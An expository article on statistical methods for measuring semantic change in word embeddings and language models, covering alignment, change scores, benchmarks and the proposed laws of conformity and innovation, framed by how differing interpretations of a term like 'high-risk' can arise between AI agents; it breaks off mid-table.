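# Statistical laws of semantic change and the ageing of language models

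## How meaning is read from patterns of word use

Semantic change is change in what a word means to the people who use it. Linguists have catalogued its forms since the nineteenth century. More recently, researchers have begun to use computers to measure it in large collections of dated text, and some have proposed statistical laws describing which words change fastest. Language change also affects language models, the systems behind current AI assistants, because each learned from text that stops at some date.

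Suppose two AI agents (programs that run on language models and act on someone's behalf) settle payments between two companies. They agree that "high-risk" transactions need a person's approval. A year later, one company replaces its agent with one that runs on a newer model. Nobody edits the agreement, and messages still arrive in the right format, but the new agent lets through a transfer that the old one would have held for approval.

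People may have started to use "high-risk" differently in the meantime, and the newer model would have learned from the newer text. The agent that nobody replaced may be out of date, because its training text ends earlier. Or usage may not have changed, and the new model may apply the term differently because its developers trained it differently or its operator gave it other instructions. Changes in human usage, outdated models and disagreements between agents are separate things, and evidence of one is not by itself evidence of another.

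Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*. A policy agent tells an execution agent to "flag high-risk cases", meaning any concern, but the execution agent takes the phrase to cover only severe ones. Such a mismatch makes a system flag routine cases or miss real threats, depending on which agent reads the phrase more broadly, and it goes unnoticed until a breach occurs. Technical message standards alone do not prevent it. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), an analysis of agent protocols, separates a message's delivery and format from a semantic layer, where agents have to interpret the message alike.

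Two fields of research are relevant to the payment agents. One uses computational methods to study semantic change over decades or centuries of human writing. The other, which is newer, tests how well language models handle text written after their training. Neither was designed to study agreements between agents, so applying their results to such an agreement requires some care.

### Kinds of semantic change

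Three English examples recur in this literature: *gay* moved from "cheerful" to "homosexual", *broadcast* from scattering seed to transmitting by radio, and *awful* from "full of awe" to "terrible". *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2016) dates the start of these shifts to about 1950 for *gay*, about 1920 for *broadcast* and some time before 1800 for *awful*, based on attestations in the Oxford English Dictionary. These dates are rough. Some speakers called homosexual men *gay* decades before 1950, but the use became common only around the middle of the century. Word meanings usually change in this way, with old and new uses coexisting for a long time while the balance between them shifts across many speakers.

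Linguists classify changes in meaning by their result. The most widely used scheme dates back to Leonard Bloomfield in 1933. *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (Kutuzov, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, illustrates it with old examples. In narrowing, a word comes to cover less. Old English *mete* meant food of any kind, but *meat* now means edible flesh. Broadening is the reverse, as when Middle English *dogge*, the name of one breed, became the name of the whole species. A word's connotations can also become more positive, as with *knight*, which once meant a boy or servant, or more negative, as with *awful*.

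A word can also gain a sense and keep the ones it had. *Record* came to refer to tapes and albums in the twentieth century, but it still means a written account. These kinds of change overlap, and a single word may undergo several of them. *Broadcast* first gained a new sense and then mostly lost its older one, except in farming.

Kutuzov and colleagues also distinguish slow drift in a word's core meaning from cultural shifts in what people associate with it. *Syria* became associated with *war* after an armed conflict began there, though it still named the same country. Other words come to refer to different things as the world changes. *Car* once referred to vehicles without motors, but technical progress changed what it refers to. "High-risk" could easily change in the same way. If fraudsters change their methods, the label should apply to different transactions, even if its dictionary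 definition stays the same.

### Words as lists of numbers

Computers usually represent a word's meaning by the contexts in which it appears. The distributional hypothesis, which linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth formulated in the 1950s, holds that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with *ongchoi*, a loanword from Cantonese. A reader who doesn't know the word sees it used for something that is sautéed with garlic, served over rice, and has leaves eaten in a salty sauce. Spinach and chard appear in similar contexts, so ongchoi is probably a leafy green (it is water spinach). Harris also held that the size of a difference in meaning corresponds roughly to the size of the difference in contexts. Measuring semantic change depends on this stronger claim, because it requires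 estimating how much a meaning has changed, not only whether it has.

The simplest way to represent a word's contexts as numbers is to count the words that appear near it. The rows below come from Jurafsky and Martin's counts over a Wikipedia corpus. Each cell gives the number of times the row word occurred near the column word.

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
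| strawberry | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word by the other words that appear near it. Researchers call such a list a word embedding. A real embedding of this type has one number for each word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 in all, and most of them are zero.

A vector can also be pictured as an arrow from the origin of a space, here one with three dimensions. Two words with similar company have arrows that point in nearly the same direction, and the standard measure of this is the cosine of the angle between them:

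$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{v\cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}=\frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists cell by cell and adds up the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. Because counts are never negative, the result runs from 0 (no context words in common) to 1 (the same direction). It is 0.996 for *digital* and *information*, and 0.018 for *cherry* and *information*. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine, so the distances for these pairs are 0.004 and 0.982.

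The division matters because frequent words have long arrows. Without it, *cherry* scores 40,716 with *information* and only 26,520 with *strawberry*, because *information* occurs so often. With it, *cherry* and *strawberry* score above 0.999, which makes them almost identical. But dividing by length doesn't make up for a lack of data. The row for *strawberry* is based on only 60 observations, so a few unusual recipes could change its direction much more than they would change the direction of *information*.

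Most work on semantic change uses shorter lists of 50 to 1,000 numbers, which an algorithm learns from the text instead of counting how often words occur together. In the best-known method, the skip-gram algorithm of the software word2vec, every word starts with random numbers. When the algorithm finds *apricot* next to *jam* in the text, it moves the vectors of the two words slightly closer together and moves *apricot* away from a few words picked at random, such as *matrix* and *Tolstoy*. After many passes through the text, words with similar neighbours have similar vectors. The individual numbers no longer stand for anything a person could name, but the cosine between two vectors still measures how similarly the words are used.

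An embedding of this kind gives each word one vector for all its senses. *Mouse*, for example, has a single vector that covers both the rodent and the computer device. If people start writing about the device more often, the vector moves, even though neither sense is new.

The result also depends on the window, the number of words on each side that count as neighbours. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment in which the nearest words to *Hogwarts*, the school in the Harry Potter books, were other fictional schools when the window was two words on each side. When it was five, they were characters and things from the same books. So "similar meaning" can refer to words of the same kind, which a narrow window favours, or to words on the same topic, which a wide one favours.

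Context is only a proxy. Hamilton and colleagues found *male* among the words whose vectors had moved furthest between the 1900s and the 1990s, and judged that its meaning had not changed; writers had begun to use it in discussions of gender equality. The cosine distance between a word's vectors from two periods, its change score, therefore records a change of company, which may or may not be a change of meaning. (Vectors from two periods also need some preparation before anyone can compare them.)

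### Language models and the dates of their text

A language model is a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with "so long and thanks for", after which a model might give *all* a probability of 0.44 and *the* 0.33. To write text, the system picks a word from this distribution, adds it to the string and starts again. (Strictly, models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

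In a stage called pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next word over billions of words of text, much of it from snapshots of the web. After each wrong guess, a procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside its neural network, to make the right word a little more probable. If *difficult* and *hard* appear in similar contexts, such as beside steep hills and tricky decisions, the model ends up treating the two words alike, as the distributional hypothesis suggests. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Distributional Semantics* treats large language models as a generalization of the older methods, with a bottom layer of word-like embeddings that serves as the model's lexicon. The layers above adjust each vector to its sentence, so *mouse* can have different vectors near *cheese* and near *keyboard*.

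A language model's training text includes little or nothing written after a date called the training cutoff. The text from before the cutoff spans many years, so the model's sense of a word blends its uses across those years instead of matching its use in the final month. An agent can partly get around the cutoff by using a search engine to read newer pages. Those pages affect its answers in that conversation, but its weights stay the same, so the next conversation starts without them.

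Developers also train a model after pretraining. They show it instructions with good responses, train it to prefer some answers over others, and reward it for correct solutions to problems that a program can check. Any of this can change how the model handles a word such as "high-risk", even if the way the public writes has not changed.

To find out how well a model predicts a given text, researchers use perplexity. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, defines it as the inverse of the probability that the model gives to the whole text, normalized for length. For a text of $N$ words,

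$$\text{perplexity}(W)=P(w_1w_2\ldots w_N)^{-1/N}$$

A lower perplexity is better. The chapter's example is a language with three words, *red*, *blue* and *green*, and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3, equivalent to choosing at random among three options at every step. A model trained on text in which *red* is common, which gives *red* a probability of 0.8 and the other words 0.1 each, has a perplexity of 1.89.

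If fashions change and the next text reads "blue blue blue blue red", the second model's perplexity jumps to about 6.6, more than double that of the model with no information about the colours. The text has changed, but the model's weights have not. This is basically how a model goes stale, and it shows why fitting old text more closely can make a model worse at predicting new text.

Perplexity can rise when a text differs from the training text in topic or genre as well as in date, so a researcher measuring the effect of date has to keep topic and genre constant. Two models' perplexities are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary. Lower perplexity also does not always mean better performance on a task.

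### Usage and application

Everything described so far concerns usage, or how a whole population of writers uses a word. Embeddings summarize usage, and perplexity measures how closely a model's predictions match it. The two payment agents depend instead on sorting the same transactions into the same categories.

The application of a term is the set of cases to which an agent says the term applies. Schoenegger and colleagues define this precisely over a fixed collection of cases. For each case, an agent assents to the term, dissents from it or stays neutral, and the pattern of verdicts is the term's meaning for that agent, relative to that collection. Their definition does not refer to vectors or a model's inner workings. Two agents contradict each other on a case when one assents and the other dissents.

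Agents can apply a term differently even when its usage has not changed. If the two payment agents review the same hundred transactions and each marks twelve as high-risk, but only five appear on both lists, they flag transactions at the same rate yet disagree on fourteen of them. Both models may still place "high-risk" close to *fraud* and *default*, and both may predict the text of a compliance manual equally well. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that such differences can arise even between agents that started from the same trained model, once their operators fine-tune them, update them separately or give them different standing instructions.

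A phrase's vector can also move while its use in a particular task stays the same. If an epidemic fills the newspapers with "high-risk patients", the phrase "high-risk" appears alongside new words, its vector moves a long way, and a model trained before the epidemic predicts the news badly. Two agents that sort bank transfers might still agree about whether each one is high-risk.

Usage and application are still connected, because a model learns much of how to apply a term from how people use it. People write about particular loans, patients and payments and call some of them high-risk, and a model trained on enough of this text learns where writers tend to draw the line. If writers begin to draw it elsewhere, a model trained after the change may well do the same. A shift in usage is therefore a reason to suspect a shift in application, but only verdicts on particular cases can settle whether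 application has shifted.

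## From a historical corpus to a change score

Researchers measure how much a word's meaning has changed by comparing its embeddings from two periods of a historical corpus, a collection of dated texts grouped by period. Hamilton and colleagues developed the best-known version of this procedure in 2016, and most of its steps are still in use.

### Corpora and decades

They worked with six corpora in four languages and cut each one into decades.

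| Corpus | Language | Words | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books, all genres | English | 850 billion | 1800–1999 |
| Google Books, fiction | English | 75 billion | 1800–1999 |
| Corpus of Historical American English | English | 410 million | 1810–2009 |
| Google Books, all genres | French | 190 billion | 1800–1999 |
| Google Books, all genres | German | 43 billion | 1800–1999 |
| Google Books, all genres | Chinese | 60 billion | 1950–1999 |

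Google's collections cover about 6% of all books ever published, but the mix of books in them shifts over time. Scientific terms dominated the list of words that had moved furthest in the full English collection, because the sample of books had changed. The American corpus keeps a steady balance of genres, but it is about 2,000 times smaller than the full English collection, so many words are rare in it.

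### Three kinds of embedding

Hamilton and colleagues built embeddings for every decade in three different ways, counting the four words on each side as a word's neighbours.

Positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI) starts from a table of co-occurrence counts. It replaces each count with a measure of how much more often two words appear together than chance would predict:

$$M_{ij}=\max\left\{\log\frac{\hat p(w_i,c_j)}{\hat p(w_i)\,\hat p(c_j)}-\alpha,\;0\right\}$$

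The numerator is the share of all neighbouring pairs in the corpus that consist of the word $w_i$ and the context word $c_j$. The denominator is the share expected if the two words occurred independently. The constant $\alpha$ sets how far above chance a pair's frequency must be for the pair to get a positive value. With the researchers' setting of log 5, a pair that occurs eight times as often as chance predicts gets log 8 − log 5, or 0.47, and a pair that occurs four times as often gets zero. Pairs that never occur also get zero, because their logarithm would be minus infinity and the formula sets negative values to zero.

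PPMI is unreliable for rare words. If two words each occur once among a million pairs, and both are in the same pair, they appear together a million times as often as chance predicts. One odd sentence can therefore produce the largest number in a word's row.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) compresses the PPMI table from tens of thousands of columns to 300, keeping as much of its pattern as 300 columns can. This helps when two words have similar but not identical neighbours. If *nurse* appears near *doctor*, and *midwife* near *physician*, then *nurse* and *midwife* have no column in common in the full table. But the columns for *doctor* and *physician* resemble each other across the vocabulary, so the compression largely merges them, which brings *nurse* and *midwife* closer together.

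Skip-gram with negative sampling, the word2vec method described earlier, learns its 300 numbers per word directly from the text, without building a table. Training for one decade can start from the previous decade's vectors instead of random numbers.

### Aligning two decades

PPMI vectors from different decades are directly comparable because each column stands for the same context word throughout. SVD and skip-gram vectors are not, because training determines only how words lie relative to one another. Rotating all of a decade's vectors together leaves the cosines between words unchanged, so the rotated vectors fit the text equally well. Two training runs can therefore produce vectors with different orientations.

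A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the problem and the remedy.

| | Earlier decade | Later decade | Earlier decade after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| seed | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| radio | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| broadcast | (0.96, 0.28) | (−0.96, 0.28) | (−0.28, 0.96) |

In the earlier decade, *broadcast* lies close to *seed*, with a cosine of 0.96. In the later one, it lies equally close to *radio*. Comparing the two decades directly is useless because *seed* and *radio* each have a cosine distance of 1 from their earlier vectors, even though their relation to each other has not changed, and *broadcast* has a distance of 1.84. Rotating the earlier vectors 90 degrees anticlockwise puts *seed* and *radio* exactly on their later positions. *Broadcast* is then at a cosine distance of 0.46 from its later position, which reflects its actual move.

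With 300 dimensions and a whole vocabulary, Hamilton and colleagues found the rotation by solving what mathematicians call the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

$$\mathbf R^{(t)}=\arg\min_{\mathbf Q^\top\mathbf Q=\mathbf I}\left\|\mathbf Q\mathbf W^{(t)}-\mathbf W^{(t+1)}\right\|_F$$

Here $\mathbf W^{(t)}$ holds the vectors of decade $t$, one column per word, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared differences. The solution is the matrix $\mathbf Q$ that brings the two decades as close together as possible. The condition $\mathbf Q^\top\mathbf Q=\mathbf I$ permits only rotations and mirror images, which leave every cosine within a decade unchanged. (Procrustes was a bandit in Greek myth who stretched his victims or cut off their limbs to make them fit a bed. The orthogonal version allows neither.)

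The procedure has no list of stable words, so it fits all the words at once, including those that changed. With only the three words in the example, the best fit would be a turn of about 108 degrees, because this narrows the gap for *broadcast*. *Seed* and *radio* would then each show a distance of 0.05 without having moved, and the distance for *broadcast* would fall to 0.22. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, no single word affects the fit that much, but some spurious movement remains, in addition to the noise from limited samples of text.

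Once two periods share the same axes, the cosine distance between a word's two vectors gives its change score. Hamilton and colleagues calculated this score over a century to find the words that had changed most. They also calculated it between consecutive decades to get a rate of change, which they related to frequency and polysemy.

### Testing the procedure on known changes

To check their embeddings, the researchers collected 28 shifts attested by earlier studies or the Oxford English Dictionary. In each, a pair of words should have moved closer together or further apart, such as *gay* and *homosexual* or *broadcast* and *seed*. They calculated the cosine between each pair's vectors in every decade, then checked whether it rose or fell as expected and whether the trend was statistically significant. This test needs no alignment because the two vectors come from the same decade.

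| Method | Corpus | Correct direction | Significant trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPMI | Google Books, English | 77.1% | 51.9% |
| PPMI | Historical American English | 85.7% | 52.4% |
| SVD | Google Books, English | 92.6% | 81.5% |
| SVD | Historical American English | 95.8% | 62.5% |
| Skip-gram | Google Books, English | 100.0% | 88.9% |
| Skip-gram | Historical American English | 87.5% | 50.0% |

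These figures are corrected; the first version of the paper reported higher ones. Guessing would get the direction right about half the time, so all three methods detect some real change. Skip-gram did best on the large corpus but found a significant trend for only half of the pairs in the small one, where SVD did better.

In that test, the researchers knew in advance which words to look at. Finding changes that nobody has listed is harder. To test this, they ranked the words in English fiction by change score between the 1900s and the 1990s, and looked up each method's top ten in dictionaries and the historical literature. They judged 70% of the skip-gram list to be genuine changes, against 40% for SVD and 10% for PPMI.

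*Wanting* was one of the genuine changes, moving from "lacking" (as in "the education system is wanting") to "desiring". *Headed* once mostly described the top of something and now usually gives a direction of travel. The PPMI list consisted of words such as *know*, *got*, *would* and *think*, whose contexts had shifted along with the style of fiction. *Special*, *cover* and *romance* were artefacts that scored high because some of the scanned books included covers with advertisements on them. The percentages are only a rough guide because each list had just ten words and the method's own developers judged them.

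Researchers still use skip-gram vectors with Procrustes alignment because they take little computation. *DHPLT* (Fedorova, Kutuzov and Umarova, 2026) applied them to web pages in 41 languages from three periods between 2011 and 2024. In English, the words closest to *AI* in 2011–2015 were *multiplayer*, *NPCs* and *RPG*, when people wrote about computer-controlled characters in video games. They included *chatbots* and *robotics* in 2020–2021, and *generative* and *ChatGPT* in 2024. Pages are dated by when a crawler downloaded them, so a page may be much older than its assigned period but cannot be newer.

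### One vector for each occurrence

The lists for *AI* show that its vector moved, but not whether writers stopped discussing game characters or wrote more about chatbots. A method that gives each word one vector per period cannot distinguish these two changes. Most researchers have therefore moved to contextual embeddings since about 2021. They feed each sentence containing the word into a language model such as BERT, which uses the words on both sides, and get a separate vector for each occurrence. *Lexical Semantic Change Discovery* (2021), for example, uses up to 100 sentences per word from each period. One model processes both periods, so the vectors already share the same axes.

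In *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection*, Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2022) plotted about 7,500 occurrences of *cell* in American texts from the 1960s to the 2000s. Until the 1990s the points formed two loose clusters. They read about 20 sentences from the core of each and found that *cell* meant a prison cell in one and a biological cell in the other. In the 2000s a third cluster appeared, in which *cell* almost always referred to a mobile phone.

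To rank words, a researcher still has to reduce two such clouds of points to a single number. One common way is to average each period's vectors and take the cosine distance between the two averages, known as PRT. As *UiO-UvA at SemEval-2020 Task 1* (2020) points out, this is much like the older procedure with an extra averaging step. Another is average pairwise distance, or APD, which compares every earlier occurrence with every later one:

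$$\text{APD}(A,B)=\frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}\bigl(1-\cos(a,b)\bigr)$$

According to *A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change* (2024), PRT is meant to capture a shift in a word's dominant meaning, and APD a shift in its degree of polysemy. In *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) proposed a third measure, average minimum distance (AMD), which matches each occurrence with its closest counterpart in the other period and averages those distances in both directions.

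A simple calculation shows that the choice matters a great deal. Suppose all occurrences of a sense have the same vector, and the vectors for two senses are at right angles.

| Case | APD | PRT | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new sense takes up 10% of later uses | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.05 |
| Two senses, half of all uses each, in both periods | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the new sense barely affects PRT because the old one dominates the average. In the second case, nothing has changed, yet the word's APD score is five times as high as in the first because half of the comparisons are between different senses. AMD gives sensible scores in both cases. It can also be computed separately in each direction. In the first case, every earlier use has an exact match later, but a tenth of the later uses have no match earlier, as expected when a word gains a new sense.

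### A shared test against human judgment

To compare such measures, researchers need words whose amount of change people have established independently. *SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues, 2020) provided the first shared test of this kind, a competition open to any team. It used 37 English, 48 German, 40 Latin and 31 Swedish words. Some had changed according to historical dictionaries, and the others were stable words of the same part of speech and similar frequency.

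For each English, German or Swedish word, the organisers drew up to 100 sentences from an early period and up to 100 from a late one (1810–1860 and 1960–2010 for English). Annotators read the sentences in pairs and rated how closely the word's two uses were related, from 1 for unrelated to 4 for identical. An algorithm then grouped the uses into senses, putting pairs with high ratings in the same group and pairs with low ratings in different groups as far as possible. Latin has no native speakers, so annotators compared each Latin use with dictionary definitions instead. The work took about 1,000 hours and produced about 100,000 ratings.

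The teams had to say whether each word had gained or lost a sense, and to rank the words by how much their mix of senses had changed. The organisers illustrate the difference with *cell*:

| Sense | Uses, early period | Uses, late period |
|---|---|---|
| chamber | 12 | 4 |
| biology | 18 | 11 |
| phone | 0 | 18 |

*Cell* gained a sense, so the correct answer to the yes-or-no question is yes. For the ranking, the organisers turned each column into proportions, $P$ and $Q$, and calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between them:

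$$G(w)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}},\qquad M_i=\frac{P_i+Q_i}{2}$$

The distance runs from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for no overlap, and is 0.60 for *cell*. The two questions can have different answers. Swedish *ledning* gained a sense, but a fairly uncommon one, so its distance is only 0.34. German *Eintagsfliege*, which can mean a mayfly or a passing fad, kept its two main senses, but their shares changed so much that its distance is 0.66.

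Thirty-three teams submitted 186 systems. The best one answered the yes-or-no question correctly for 68.7% of words, averaged over the four languages, while answering "no change" every time would have scored 57.6%. On the ranking task, the best average correlation with the human ranking was 0.527, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The system that achieved this used skip-gram vectors and Procrustes alignment, which is basically the 2016 procedure with a different distance measure. The best system with contextual embeddings scored 0.374. Schlechtweg and colleagues suggest that contextual models may have done badly because their developers had trained them on other text, which could mask historical differences, and because nobody had yet worked out how best to use them.

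Contextual methods have since improved. XL-LEXEME is a model trained specifically to judge whether a word means the same in two sentences. When Goworek and Dubossarsky tested it on seven languages, its average correlation with human rankings was 0.635 with APD and 0.643 with PRT. A variant of nearest-match scoring raised the correlation to 0.694. Another option is to ask a chatbot directly. An overview of the field, *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026), cites a 2025 comparison in which BERT-like models outperformed ChatGPT, especially on fine distinctions over short periods. The comparison used older versions of ChatGPT, so the result may not hold for current models.

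### Problems with the benchmark

Researchers have since used the 2020 test to evaluate many systems, so its faults affect much of what they know about change scores. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) found problems with the test's concept of change, its text and its size.

The test treats a word's meaning as a set of separate senses, but many uses fall between senses, and meanings often shift gradually. The official answers also depend on how the annotators rated the sentences and how the algorithm grouped them. The annotators agreed moderately, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.60. Phan-Tat and colleagues found that the official answers appear to miss a change in German *Seminar*, whose meaning moved from a university department towards a course. The official label is "no change", and the word ranks 39th out of 48.

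How researchers process the annotators' ratings also affects which words count as changed. Aida, Mochihashi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Semantic Change Detection via Usage Similarities*, applied a different statistical test to the ratings, which counts a word as changed if the ratings for pairs within a period follow a different pattern from those for pairs across periods. Their verdicts matched the official labels for 76% of English words, 80% of German words and 89% of Swedish words. Aida and colleagues present this as a success because it beats the systems that worked from embeddings, but it also means that two reasonable ways of processing the same kind of human judgments disagree on about a quarter of the English words.

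The text itself is often damaged. In samples of 100 lines per period, Phan-Tat and colleagues counted 212 scanning errors in the earlier Swedish text and 68 in the later German text. In the English corpus, the automatic labelling of nouns and verbs went wrong for several target words. For instance, "They sail round an island without landing" counts as a use of the noun *land*. Such mistakes may have affected the official scores too.

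Finally, the word lists are short. With 37 English words, a system that gets half right has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. Correlations are just as uncertain. The winner of the ranking had a correlation of 0.42 for English, with a 95% range of roughly 0.11 to 0.66 by the critics' formula. Small differences between systems therefore mean little. Phan-Tat and colleagues still consider the benchmark useful, but only as a partial test.

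### Searching a whole vocabulary

A short list of chosen words also makes the task easier than it is in practice, where a researcher usually wants to find the changed words among thousands that stayed the same. Umarova, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Current Semantic-change Quantification Methods Struggle with Discovery in the Wild*, tested this on the English texts from the 2020 competition and on all the posts and comments from 2011–2013 and 2017 on an online forum for Liverpool Football Club supporters.

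They ran several methods on most of the vocabulary, leaving out very rare and very common words, and removed proper names from the results. Volunteers then checked the 15 highest-ranked words by reading five sentences from each period for each word and judging whether its main sense differed. The figures below are for BERT embeddings, without further statistical corrections.

| Method | Genuine changes in top 15, competition texts | Genuine changes in top 15, Liverpool forum |
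|---|---|---|
| Distance between average vectors | 93% | 20% |
| Clusters of occurrences | 93% | 53% |
| Words the model would put in the same place | 80% | 40% |

Umarova and colleagues also tried corrections, such as comparing each word only with others of similar frequency. In 8 of the 11 combinations of method and correction, fewer than half of the top 15 words on the forum had really changed. The same corrections did not improve the results on the competition texts.

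The gap between the two columns probably has a lot to do with time. The competition texts are more than a century apart, so many words had changed and almost any method would find some. The forum texts are only a few years apart. When few words have changed, most of the words that even a decent method ranks highest will be false alarms, so a good result over a century is a poor guide to performance over a few years. However, these are only two English datasets, and the Liverpool forum is an unusual community.

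Methods could have high precision at the top of the list and still rank known changes far down it. Umarova and colleagues took the 15 words in each dataset that earlier annotators had marked as most changed, and checked where the methods ranked them. A perfect method would have given them an average rank of 8. Without corrections, the best average was 351 on the forum and 3,405 on the competition texts.

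### Why words score high

Kutuzov and colleagues investigated what causes high scores. They combined APD and PRT to score 690 English words for change between consecutive decades from the 1960s to the 2000s. None of the ten highest scores belonged to a textbook change of meaning.

The highest score was for *banish* between the 1980s and the 1990s. The corpus for the 1990s includes almost all of a novel whose main character is called Banish, and the researchers had converted all text to lower case, which made the name identical to the verb. *Mg* scored high because recipes listing "mg cholesterol" entered the corpus in the 1990s. For *indirectly*, the cause was a single long article about company executives who held shares "directly and indirectly". *Traditionally* kept its meaning but appeared less often before adjectives. *Progressive* scored high between every pair of decades because its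 contexts vary so much at any time, like those of the stable word with two senses in the calculation above.

The older skip-gram method had different false alarms. Nearly all of its top ten were names, such as *Jessica*, *Clayton* and *Josh*, which are easy to filter out. Some names move as *Syria* did, because events change what people write about them. Umarova and colleagues give the example of Fernando Torres, a footballer who left Liverpool for another club.

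A low score does not prove that a word's meaning was stable. When *cell* acquired its mobile phone sense, its score was 0.695, slightly below the average of about 0.70 for all the words in the study. The scale has no threshold above which a change is real, and scores from different methods are not comparable. A high score means that the word's contexts differed more between two sets of text than those of most other words under the same method. The cause may be a new sense, a new topic or a different selection of texts, and it is usually necessary to read the sentences to tell which.

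Kutuzov and colleagues recommend checking a change score by randomly splitting the text of a single period and calculating the score between the halves. If that score is as high as the one between periods, the difference between periods probably has nothing to do with time. Rare words are especially likely to fail this check. If a word has two equally common senses and occurs only once in each half, there is a 50% chance that its two occurrences have different senses.

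## The proposed laws of frequency and polysemy

A change score for a single word is unreliable, but random errors should largely cancel out over thousands of words if they do not depend on what is being studied. Hamilton and colleagues therefore looked for general patterns in how fast words change. *Cat* has meant the same animal since Proto-Germanic, while *cast*, from Old Norse *kasta*, "to throw", can now mean a group of actors or a hardened bandage. They asked whether a word's frequency and polysemy help to explain such differences.

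Earlier research on other kinds of language change did not settle whether frequency should speed up or slow down semantic change. Frequent words tend to undergo some sound changes faster than rare ones, but they also keep irregular forms longer, such as *went* in English.

The researchers proposed two laws. Under the law of conformity, more frequent words change meaning more slowly. Under the law of innovation, words with more senses change meaning faster than equally frequent words with fewer senses. Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman used control corpora to challenge both laws in 2017. *Beyond frequency measures* (2026) describes the link between frequency and change of meaning as still debated.

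### The regression model

Each data point in the analysis is one word in one pair of consecutive decades. For *cast* in the 1950s and 1960s, for instance, the model uses the word's frequency and polysemy in the 1950s to predict its change score between the two decades:

$$\tilde\Delta^{(t)}(w)=\beta_f\log f^{(t)}(w)+\beta_d\log d^{(t)}(w)+\beta_t+z_w+\varepsilon_w^{(t)}$$

The left side is the logarithm of the word's change score over the next decade, standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On the right, $f$ is the word's frequency and $d$ is its polysemy score. The coefficients $\beta_f$ and $\beta_d$ measure how strongly frequency and polysemy are each related to change when the other is held constant.

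The fixed effect $\beta_t$ gives each decade its own baseline. If the sample of books changes a lot between two decades, most words may appear to move further than usual, and this term absorbs the difference. The random intercept $z_w$ gives each word its own baseline, because some words move faster or slower in every decade than their frequency and polysemy predict. Without it, the model would treat ten measurements of *cast* as coming from ten unrelated words. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the remaining error.

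The analysis covers only words that occurred more than 500 times in both decades and excludes stop words (very common function words such as *the* and *of*), so it provides little evidence about new or rare terms. The researchers also skipped the first four decades of each corpus to let the vectors stabilise. The Chinese corpus has only five decades, so this rule would leave at most one pair of decades to measure.

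They used skip-gram vectors because they expected SVD to make frequent words look too stable. A frequent word appears more often in the text, so its vector for each decade is more precise, and its vectors from two decades match more closely than a rare word's even if neither word has changed. They started skip-gram training for each decade from the previous decade's vectors, which they thought would avoid this problem. They added that this might even create the opposite bias, since training adjusts the vectors of frequent words more often and can move them further from their starting points.

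### What the coefficients mean

The researchers ran the regression in seven settings: French, German, Chinese and four versions of the English data. The frequency coefficient was negative and statistically significant in all of them, ranging from −1.24 to −0.30. The polysemy coefficient was always positive, from 0.08 to 0.53. The fastest-changing words should therefore be fairly rare and appear in many kinds of context.

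If the frequency coefficient is −0.5, the model predicts that a word ten times as frequent as another, and equally polysemous, will have a standardised log change score that is lower by 0.5 × ln 10, or about 1.15 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, this is the difference between an average word and one that changes more slowly than about 87% of words. With the coefficients at the two ends of the reported range, the difference would be 0.69 or 2.86 standard deviations.

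Hamilton and colleagues summarise their result as a power law, in which change is proportional to $f^{\beta_f}$ times $d^{\beta_d}$, but this overlooks the standardisation of the scores. If the log scores had a standard deviation of $s$ before rescaling, the raw cosine distance is proportional to $f^{s\beta_f}$, and the exponent equals the coefficient only if $s$ is 1. For a hypothetical $s$ of 0.4, a coefficient of −0.5 becomes an exponent of −0.2. A tenfold rise in frequency then reduces the distance by 37%, compared with 68% if the exponent were −0.5. The coefficients therefore give the direction of the effect and its size relative to the spread of scores, but not how far a word's vector moves.

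The frequency coefficient does not show that a word's meaning becomes more stable when the word becomes more common. It combines differences in frequency between words with changes in the same word's frequency over time, and the differences between words are usually much larger.

### Measuring polysemy with a network

Counting senses in a dictionary is the obvious way to measure polysemy, but dictionaries disagree about how many senses a word has. The researchers measured contextual diversity instead. They built a network of the 10,000 most frequent words in each language, leaving out stop words, and linked two words if they appeared together more often than chance would predict. A word's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs among its neighbours that also have a link to each other. The polysemy score is the same number with a minus sign:

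$$d(w)=-\,\frac{\text{pairs of neighbours with a link}}{\text{all pairs of neighbours}}$$

Three invented examples show how this works. Each word has four neighbours, which make six pairs.

| Word | Neighbours | Pairs with a link | Clustering coefficient | Polysemy score |
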